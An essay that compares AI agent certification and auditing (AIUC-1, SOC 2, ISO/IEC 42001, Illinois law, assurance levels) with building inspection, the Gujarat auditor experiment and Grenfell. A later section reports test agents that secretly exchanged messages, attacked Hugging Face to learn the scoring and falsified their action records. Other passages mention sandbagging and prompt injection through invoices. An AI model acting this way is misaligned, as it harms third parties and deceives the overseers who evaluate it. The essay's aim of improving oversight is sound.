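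### Changes in 2026

The July 2026 release has two requirements aimed largely at agents that write software. The first is that a coding agent's maker should scan what users paste in for secrets, such as passwords and the keys that let programs use a service, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and store any that the agent needs in a protected place. The second covers the safety of the code. The agent should write database queries in a form that prevents SQL injection. It should also check that any outside software package it recommends exists, because an attacker can publish a harmful package under a plausible name and wait for someone to install it.

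These rules resemble prescriptive building rules, since each addresses a known fault with a known remedy. A reviewer can search the agent's code for a password or an unsafe query. It is much harder to check whether an agent will avoid "deception", which AIUC-1 lists among harmful outputs.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on a new certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects the information it handles. Licensed accountants perform SOC 2 examinations against criteria that the AICPA maintains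 and is now revising. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that a public consultation opened in October, and the Journal of Accountancy gives mid-January as the deadline for comments.

A SOC 2 examination can cover who is able to open the shopkeeper's ledger and how the accounting company stores it. AIUC-1 adds an examination of what an agent does once it has legitimate access. Pairing the two could also spread AIUC-1 quickly. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, SOC 2 was voluntary too, but became effectively compulsory for many suppliers when large customers began to insist on it. Accounting software may be moving the same way. In November BlackLine announced that it was the first financial operations platform built on agents to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). But a traveller booking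 a week in Lisbon doesn't have a large customer's power to insist on certification.

### What AIUC-1 leaves open

A building code sets a number that the floor of a flat must meet, but none of AIUC-1's 51 requirements sets a limit on how often an agent can fail a test and still pass. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a hypothetical example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. Testers try to make the agent misuse its tools, and they report the acceptance criteria, the failures they found and the remaining risk. The financial institution then decides whether that risk is acceptable. Most shopkeepers, unlike banks, don't have staff who can make that decision.

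A standard for AI agents could easily set a maximum failure rate, but the number would be hard to justify. An engineer can calculate how a beam will respond to a load of 138 pounds per square foot. No comparable theory connects an agent's failure rate on a set of test attacks to the losses its users will suffer, partly because a tester's attacks may be easier or harder than a criminal's. Fire tests have the same weakness, but after a century of real fires, code writers have some idea of how much protection a wall with a one-hour fire rating provides.

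For some controls, the calculation is possible. If a booking agent can spend at most 500 euros a day and the traveller checks the account once a week, a hijacked agent could spend at most 3,500 euros before the traveller had a chance to notice, however cleverly the attacker wrote the instructions. This assumes that the payment system enforces the limit and the agent can't change it. Read-only access to a ledger gives a similar guarantee against altered entries. These limits are the nearest thing in AIUC-1 to a load calculation. Filters and training that make a model less likely to go wrong also help, but only testing and experience can show how much.

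AIUC-1 also leaves much of the choice of hazards to the company. The company must list the risks relevant to its agent and setting, and part of the outside testing is based on that list. For the agent that sorts a landlord's repair requests, the most serious risk is that it will treat a sparking socket as routine. If the company omits that risk, the testers may spend their time on offensive language instead. A builder, by contrast, can't leave fire off the list of hazards a block of flats must withstand. AIUC-1 also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which is of some use to the tenant but doesn't get an urgent repair done sooner.

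### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST

Many companies advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. An auditor would therefore ask who approves a new use of AI and how the company assesses its risks. According to Sigman, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization governs AI in general, whereas AIUC-1 examines a particular agent in use. Companies can hold both certificates, as KPMG and Fieldguide do.

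An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives some reason to expect an AI company to take care, but almost no reason to believe that a particular agent will resist malicious instructions on a web page. Similarly, a construction firm that keeps excellent records will probably build better than one that doesn't, but the tenant still needs somebody to check the building. A user who sees only the word "certified" could easily assume that the agent itself has been checked.

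The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an *AI Risk Management Framework*, which advises organizations on how to identify, measure and manage risks throughout a system's life. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider it the most explicit existing treatment of continuous evaluation, but following it is voluntary. NIST has also begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *NIST CAISI Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, supports industry's work on security and on ways for agents to prove their identity. Meta Intelligence reports that a profile for making agents work together was due in the last quarter of 2026. Shared rules on identity would help a bank tell a customer's agent from an impostor, but they would not establish that the customer's agent is safe.

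### How much harm does compliance prevent?

The most serious objection to all these standards is that they list sensible measures without evidence of how much those measures reduce harm. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the standard as a claim that, like any new certification, needs scrutiny before it becomes credible. AIUC itself states that certification doesn't guarantee safety, and a KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the firm's certificate was evidence of rigour but did not eliminate risk.

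As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of the harm done by certified and uncertified agents. KPMG's 900 tests indicate how much effort went into testing. They would become evidence of safety if agents that passed such tests went on to cause fewer losses than agents that failed or never took them.

A study like the Florida one would be hard to carry out. Suppose that one uncertified agent in a hundred causes a serious loss each year, and that certification halves the rate. Researchers would have to follow about 4,700 certified agents and as many uncertified ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, certification might not explain the difference. Florida's builders had to follow the building code, but companies choose whether to apply for AIUC-1, and those that do may already be more careful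 than the rest.

The controls may still be useful even though their effect is unproven. Someone who caps an agent's spending can know without a trial that the cap limits losses, and builders used fire doors before anyone had good statistics on them. But the lack of proof is a reason not to treat the whole certificate as having a known effect. The earlier worked example used an invented figure for the share of unsafe agents that pass the check, 30%, and nobody can yet replace it with a measured one for AIUC-1.

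### Certifying processes or outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, argue that certification should assess outcomes, meaning a system's effects on people and institutions over time. They distinguish outcomes from outputs, such as benchmark scores and simulated attack results, which describe a system in controlled conditions. An agent can do well on such tests and still cause harm that accumulates slowly once people rely on it for their work.

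A comparison of ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the European Union's AI Act, found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. In nearly all of them, the people whom AI affects most have the least say. The proposed remedy is a certificate with several tiers, modelled partly on LEED, the rating system for green buildings. Companies could enter at the lowest tier with evidence they already have, but would need stronger evidence of real-world results to reach higher tiers.

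One objection is that outcomes are hard to measure and arrive late. The Florida study needed ten years of insurance records. A developer may replace an agent's underlying model several times before even one year of losses is available, so those losses would describe a version of the agent that no longer exists. Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond that leading AI companies already produce much of the necessary evidence, including test results, monitoring logs, governance documents and incident records, and that the task is to standardize it and have outsiders verify it. This only partly answers the objection. Monitoring logs and incident records may contain outcomes, but test results and governance documents are the kind of evidence about outputs and processes that Papakonstantinou and colleagues find inadequate. The bottom tier of their scheme might look a lot like AIUC-1.

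They also demand evidence of benefit, which justified reliance on safety doesn't require. A building code doesn't require a flat to be worth the rent, because the tenant can judge that. Likewise, the traveller can tell whether a booking agent saves time, but not whether it would give the card number to a stranger.

Building control suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Inspectors approve a house by checking it against requirements before it has faced a hurricane, and researchers later use losses from many houses to find out whether those requirements were effective. Outcomes for agents may also come too late to certify a particular product, but they may still help improve the standard, because a rule about spending limits or stored passwords can apply to many successive models.

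That would require records that hardly anyone now keeps in a common form. AIUC has proposed some of them to the Financial Stability Board. Institutions would classify each incident and near miss by its cause, its consequences, the agent's set-up and the control that limited the damage. They would also record how much an agent could do, including the number and value of its transactions. These records matter as much as the incident records, because ten losses among a thousand agents is a far higher rate than ten among a million. The proposal covers only financial institutions. With similar records from software companies, researchers could test the July 2026 rules on coding agents by comparing how often agents leaked passwords before and after their makers adopted the rules.

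## Inspectors: competence, licensing and independence

Two auditors can apply the same standard to the same agent and reach opposite results if one of them knows less or has more to gain from a pass. The second premise of the argument for relying on an agent therefore requires a check by a competent and independent party. Building control has rules about competence and independence, and the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London showed how badly those rules can fail.

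### How building inspectors qualify

The United States has no national licence for building inspectors. Some states issue their own, and others leave qualifications to the city that employs the inspector. Florida has separate licences for different kinds of inspection, such as electrical and plumbing, and applicants generally need several years of experience and must pass an exam. Much of that experience comes from jobs in construction, so inspectors often learn their trade alongside people whose work they will later inspect.

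Most building inspectors work for a city or county. They earn the same salary whether a building passes or fails, and a builder who dislikes an inspector's findings can appeal but can't choose a more lenient inspector. Inspectors can still be corrupt. In 2023 a federal court sentenced a former senior building inspector in San Francisco to prison for accepting illegal payments linked to his inspections.

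Some inspections, such as checking the welds in a steel frame, need more time or specialist knowledge than a city inspector has. For these, the International Building Code requires the owner, and not the contractor, to hire a specialist agency that the building official has approved. The agency must be independent of the contractor whose work it inspects, and must tell the official about possible conflicts of interest. But the owner pays the agency, and an owner who plans to sell flats in the building may be in as much of a hurry as the contractor.

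Washington, D.C. has also let private agencies review plans and inspect construction for ordinary work since the early 2000s. *D.C.'s Third-Party Program* (Colón, 2025), an account by the programme's manager, describes how the city supervises them. The Department of Buildings certifies about 100 agencies after reviewing their insurance, qualifications and years of experience, and considers past performance when they apply to renew. It checks project records to confirm that the required inspections took place. Its own inspectors also visit sites during or shortly after a private inspection to see whether the agency noticed the defects. Penalties range from a warning for filing the wrong form to removal from the programme for negligence that could endanger lives.

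In 2021 the department introduced an online system that records the inspector's location, which makes it harder to report on a site nobody visited. Agencies had been submitting a few hundred inspection reports a year, but submitted almost 60,000 in the 2024 fiscal year. Most of that increase probably reflects better reporting, since the city can hardly have had so few inspections before. Colón doesn't say how many defects the private inspectors missed, which would be the best evidence of whether the supervision works.

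### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the inspector comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants that disclosed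 what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). An honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors working at the going price were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

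| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the rest 40,000, which kept the average fee unchanged. Near the end of that year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some of the plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers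 could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would look plausible. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the amount by which readings typically vary. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

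Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave much the same result, so the improvement came from firms reporting more truthfully when they had less to gain from lying, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The firms held the same certification under both systems, so a licensing exam would not have revealed the problem.

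The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If auditors were only paid more, a plant could still bribe them. If the regulator made back-checks but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. Evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped too. But a government that adopted only one part, such as the central pool, would have no good reason to expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

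Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Two people with the same equipment can measure pollution at the same outlet and compare their numbers. Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant or close it, which gave owners a reason to respond to an honest report. An audit of an AI agent would need a comparable second measurement and somebody with the power to act on the result.

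### What went wrong at Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin aluminium sheets. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast. A testing laboratory, two certifying organizations, an accreditation service and a building control department were all in a position to prevent the use of dangerous materials on the tower.

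The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, had issued a certificate for the panels in January 2008. The panels could be riveted flat to a frame or folded into "cassettes" that hung on rails. A French laboratory tested both forms in 2004, and the cassettes performed far worse, but the manufacturer, Arconic, did not give that result to the BBA. In 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor to support the use of the panels on Grenfell Tower, where the contractor installed cassettes. The Inquiry also cites a 2006 email in which Arconic's UK sales representative admitted that the company had been giving customers certificates for products other than the ones they were buying.

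Arconic's concealment doesn't excuse the BBA, which was supposed to check whether the manufacturer's claims were true. Manufacturers paid for the BBA's certificates, and by the time of the refurbishment, certificates like these had become what the Inquiry calls "a powerful marketing tool". The Inquiry concluded that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between keeping its customers and examining their products rigorously.

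The insulation behind the panels had a similar history. In 2014 the Building Research Establishment, a government laboratory until it was privatized in 1997, tested a wall containing Celotex insulation. Fire-resisting boards in critical places helped the wall pass, but the laboratory's report left them out. The panel found that the laboratory had been complicit in Celotex's attempt to mislead the market. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building control departments, then issued its own certificate for the insulation. The panel found that the organization had been too willing to accept what manufacturers told it.

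The United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses the laboratories and certifiers, so it is supposed to catch such failures. The panel criticized its assessments as not rigorous enough and too dependent on the candour of the organizations being assessed. The service was an extra layer of protection of the sort Shapiro describes, but it had the same weakness as the laboratories and certifiers it assessed.

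The council's building control department still had to decide whether the refurbishment complied with the regulations. The refurbishment did not comply, but the department issued a completion certificate in 2016. The surveyor responsible told the Inquiry that he had been handling as many as 130 projects. An inspector with no time to read the drawings may approve a dangerous wall even if nobody has bribed him. The department also had to compete for work, because English law let builders choose between the council and private "approved inspectors". The panel thought this gave both kinds of inspector a reason to please the builder.

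These organizations did not check the materials independently. The certifiers relied on test reports and on the manufacturers, designers relied on the certificates, and the building control department did not redo the checks from scratch. Their approvals therefore gave much less assurance than the same number of separate examinations would have. The same is true of an AI agent with five badges that are all based on one set of tests.

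### Reforms since the fire

England now requires building inspectors to register individually and to show that they are competent for the type of building they inspect. For new blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, a national Building Safety Regulator has taken over building control, and the builder can no longer choose who does it. For these buildings, this removes the competition for customers that worried the panel. Beale & Co, a law firm, notes that the regulator became an independent body in January 2026.

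The Inquiry recommended combining the main functions of construction regulation under a single regulator. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) accepts this in principle but makes an exception for testing and certifying construction products. The government argues that a regulator that issued certificates would have a new conflict of interest. It has proposed licensing the private bodies that test and certify, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Annual report on Grenfell Tower Inquiry published*. Licensing would give those bodies an outside supervisor that could stop them working, but manufacturers could presumably still choose and pay them.

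Progress has been slow. By 10 September 2026 the UK government had completed 30 of the Inquiry's 61 outstanding recommendations, but only 9 of the 28 on construction. An independent panel has also reviewed building control, and the government published its *Progress report May 2026* (2026) alongside the panel's findings and the official response. Criminal cases may follow. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that police have given prosecutors files on 54 individuals and 20 organizations, including the housing ministry and the local council.

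### Who may audit an AI company?

AI auditors have no equivalent of the building inspector's licence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside assessment but doesn't create such a licence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

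The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. The accord allows for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only a start.

The accord also leaves the word "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't settle who is qualified to make the assessments or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to examine a narrow part of them, and then writes a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake that report for approval of the whole system.

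Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, including those for AIUC-1. Stricter rules could bring Schellman business and keep cheaper competitors out. Another working auditor asks for such rules in the full title of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord, but the auditors' interest in the outcome is a reason to be more careful about their solutions, especially if these favour qualifications that existing audit firms hold.

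Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which are the developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess internal controls and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. Penalties under the act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

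The act requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

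That ban would exclude an auditor who owned shares in the developer, but it apparently wouldn't stop the developer from choosing and paying the auditor, or from hiring a different one the following year. The Gujarat experiment changed those incentives. Auditors there had skewed their reports to keep customers, a motive that doesn't depend on owning part of a plant.

The public will also see only part of the audit report. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to see the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Some redactions are sensible, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. But a regulator who sees only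 the redacted copy can't easily tell whether the auditor did a good job. Washington's building department, by contrast, can send its own inspector to the site.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire for their audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) attributes the draft to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Virginia has passed a law requiring state officials to study a similar arrangement. Under the federal draft, as in Washington's programme for private building inspectors, a public body would decide who may inspect, but the inspected company would still choose among them.

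These measures do little for the traveller with a booking agent. They concern the developers of the most advanced models and mostly address the risk of catastrophe. The company that builds a booking agent on a model can still choose its own auditor or do without one.

### AIUC's several roles

A company that wants an outside check on a particular agent will probably come across AIUC. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the outside auditors and sells insurance against losses that agents cause. In building control, different organizations usually write the code, inspect the work and insure the finished building.

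Each combination creates a possible conflict of interest. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to write a standard that its customers can pass. Its own tests may be too easy, and an outside auditor that complained would be criticizing the organization that accredits it. AIUC also helps customers close the gaps it finds before it tests their agents, so it may end up judging the results of its own advice. The British government declined to let its construction regulator issue product certificates because of a conflict of interest, and AIUC performs more of these functions than that regulator would have.

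AIUC replies that it has a strong reason to be accurate, because as an insurer it loses money when an agent it has approved causes harm. The BBA had no comparable stake when it certified the panels used on Grenfell Tower. Underwriters Laboratories is a precedent for AIUC's approach. It began testing electrical products in the 1890s with the support of fire insurers, who wanted fewer fires, and became one of the best-known safety testers in the United States.

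The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC would earn $30,000 by certifying and insuring a doubtful agent. If the agent has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and AIUC pays all of it, the expected cost is $20,000 and approval is profitable. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is $50,000 and AIUC should refuse. But if the policy caps the payout at $400,000, the expected cost falls to $20,000 and approval is profitable again, although the agent is just as dangerous.

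The numbers are invented, but the incentive works the same way with other numbers. An insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover and cares less if another insurer carries part of the risk. If a certified company buys no insurance from AIUC, AIUC loses only some reputation when that company's agent fails. The tenant whose urgent repair an agent overlooked may suffer a loss that the landlord's policy excludes. Bearing losses is therefore a safeguard against careless certification, but it protects the insurer's money more directly than it protects the people an agent affects.

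The partnership between AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants could help because it brings in licensed accountants, who have professional rules on independence and can lose their licences. Schellman's Desai calls the joint offering a promising step, but Schellman stands to gain from it, and the institute's own members sell audits. The separation would be more convincing if an organization with no income from AIUC-1 accredited the auditors and checked a sample of AIUC's tests.

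### Accreditation and oversight

The most modest proposal is to set minimum qualifications for AI auditors and have an outside body accredit those who meet them. Desai also wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. These requirements would exclude some incompetent firms, and a shopkeeper could infer more from the word "audited" than they can now.

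It is harder to decide what an AI auditor should know. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, from assurance professionals, who are used to examining records and internal controls. Neither kind of experience is enough. An accountant might confirm that a bookkeeping agent's maker reviews every change without noticing that the agent obeys commands hidden in invoices. A security researcher might find the hidden commands but miss that nobody at the company reads the alerts. An accreditation scheme could require teams to have both kinds of experience, as Gujarat required its four-member audit teams to cover engineering, chemistry and biology.

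Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Excluding them all could leave auditors independent but unable to understand the models they audit. Florida has a narrower restriction for private building inspectors, who may not inspect buildings that their own firm designed or built. A similar rule could bar AI auditors from auditing controls they helped to create and make them wait before auditing a former employer.

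Accreditation can also fail, as it did before the Grenfell fire, so the overseer has to examine actual audits and not just the auditor's procedures. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does this for financial auditing. It registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. In its 2023 inspections, it found that in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these accountants were licensed professionals in a mature field, and AI auditors are unlikely to be more careful without similar supervision.

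The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not change who hires the auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Taking payment out of the company's hands

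The Gujarat experiment offers a model for doing so. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign each of them an accredited auditor at a fixed fee. Illinois will already require developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee, so collecting the money would not need an entirely new system. The public body would have to set the auditors' fee high enough to pay for a proper examination, or auditors would save money by doing less, as they did in Gujarat.

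A random draw could assign a developer an auditor who doesn't understand its systems or who also works for a competitor. Drawing from a short list of qualified firms, and letting developers object to real conflicts of interest, would mostly prevent this. The shortage of qualified firms is a more serious problem. If only three firms can audit a frontier model and two have recently advised its developer, only one is eligible and the choice is no longer random. Auditors also need time to learn how a company works, so assigning them for about three years might be better than drawing a new one every year. The developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news during that term.

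Assignment would be harder to arrange for deployers, since there are many more of them and most are much smaller. A company that sells a bookkeeping agent may not be able to afford a thorough audit. Random back-checks might be more practical here, because the overseer pays to repeat only a fraction of the audits, but the threat of a re-check applies to all of them. If an overseer re-examines a random 20% of an auditor's reports, an auditor who falsifies one report has an 80% chance of escaping detection. The chance falls to 33% for five falsified reports and 11% for ten.

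Re-examining a random sample of reports works best against an auditor with many clients. An auditor who depends on one frontier developer may have only one important report to falsify each year, and the sample would usually miss it. For those audits, an overseer would do better to re-examine part of every report, without announcing in advance which part.

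## Inspections: what testing an AI agent can and cannot show

Even a competent, honest auditor can miss a fault if the examination cannot reveal it. Building officials reduce this problem by inspecting footing trenches and frames before later work hides them, but an auditor of an AI agent usually arrives after the developer has trained the model.

### What there is to see inside a model

The closest equivalent to inspecting a building during construction is reviewing the record of a model's training: the text and practice tasks the developer used, the behaviour it rewarded, and the problems its staff noticed. The developer doesn't assemble the model from parts that an inspector could approve one at a time, and half-trained weights are as hard to read as finished ones. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for making accounts balance but never checked how the model did it. An auditor who saw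 the practice tasks would suspect that the model might invent an entry to close a gap, and could test for that, while a shopkeeper using the model might not notice for months.

Developers sometimes find faults this way themselves. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training by reward) because of what its models were learning to do from the data.

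An auditor with access to the model itself can also run it with its filters switched off, retrain it slightly to bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. These methods give clues about what the model will do, but not a firm prediction.

Staff can tell an auditor whether anyone follows the written procedures. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built an assessment around staff interviews and tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They examine both how people built a system and what it does, because neither alone is a complete guide to the system's quality. They assume, but don't try to prove, that better procedures lead to better systems.

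### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) arranges these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can support. Some of its authors work for organizations that test or certify AI, including AIUC, and would probably benefit from more auditing.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost | Readiness as forecast in January 2026 |
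|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; samples of training and test logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
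| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several audit teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

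The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they are examining is the one the public uses. At AAL-3, they review major training runs and releases as they happen. Of the levels below the highest, AAL-3 comes closest to inspecting work before later steps hide it.

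Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and their forecasts for the two highest levels assume that large investments would begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI, meaning systems at most about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a system built from safe components can be unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside an agent that uses many tools in sequence. Even a thorough audit of the developer would show the shopkeeper little about the permissions that the accounting-software company gave its agent.

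### How deep outsiders have looked

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues classed some recent assessments as AAL-1. Outsiders have since seen considerably more in at least one case, though that was an accident investigation, not a routine audit.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI development, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

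The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over several visits. They spoke in depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had other AI agents read most of them. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out others that it had missed.

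Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that even full access to an AI system is not enough if the system or its maker could have changed the records. They propose grading evidence by who could have tampered with it. Records that only the developer controls get a low grade, and records that tamper-proof hardware produces get the highest.

The investigation was deep but short and narrow by the standards of the AALs. AAL-2 requires at least several months and a review of the company's wider practices, whereas OpenAI limited this investigation to events between late June and 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting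 investigators in future while drafting and editing the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticized OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

Other companies have also given METR access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR published in May, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has also planned an outside review of its incidents. These engagements suggest that auditors can now get some of the evidence an AAL-2 audit needs. They don't show that any company has completed such an audit, and an AAL-3 engagement that started after January 2026 would still have years to run.

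### What 900 clean tests would show

Most certificates for agents rest on outside testing, so it matters how much we can conclude when an agent passes every test. Suppose an agent fails at a rate *p* and an auditor runs *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does, setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

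After 900 clean runs, the upper limit is therefore 3/900, or one failure in 300 tasks. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that it is. If the shopkeeper's agent enters 50 invoices a day, a rate of one in 300 would mean a failure every six working days.

KPMG's August 2026 announcement of its certificate, which rested on more than 900 tests, gives neither the number of failures nor a pass mark, so nobody outside can calculate a limit from it. The number of failures would make a large difference:

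| Failures in 900 tests | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 300 |
| 1 | about 1 in 190 |
| 5 | about 1 in 86 |
| 10 | about 1 in 53 |

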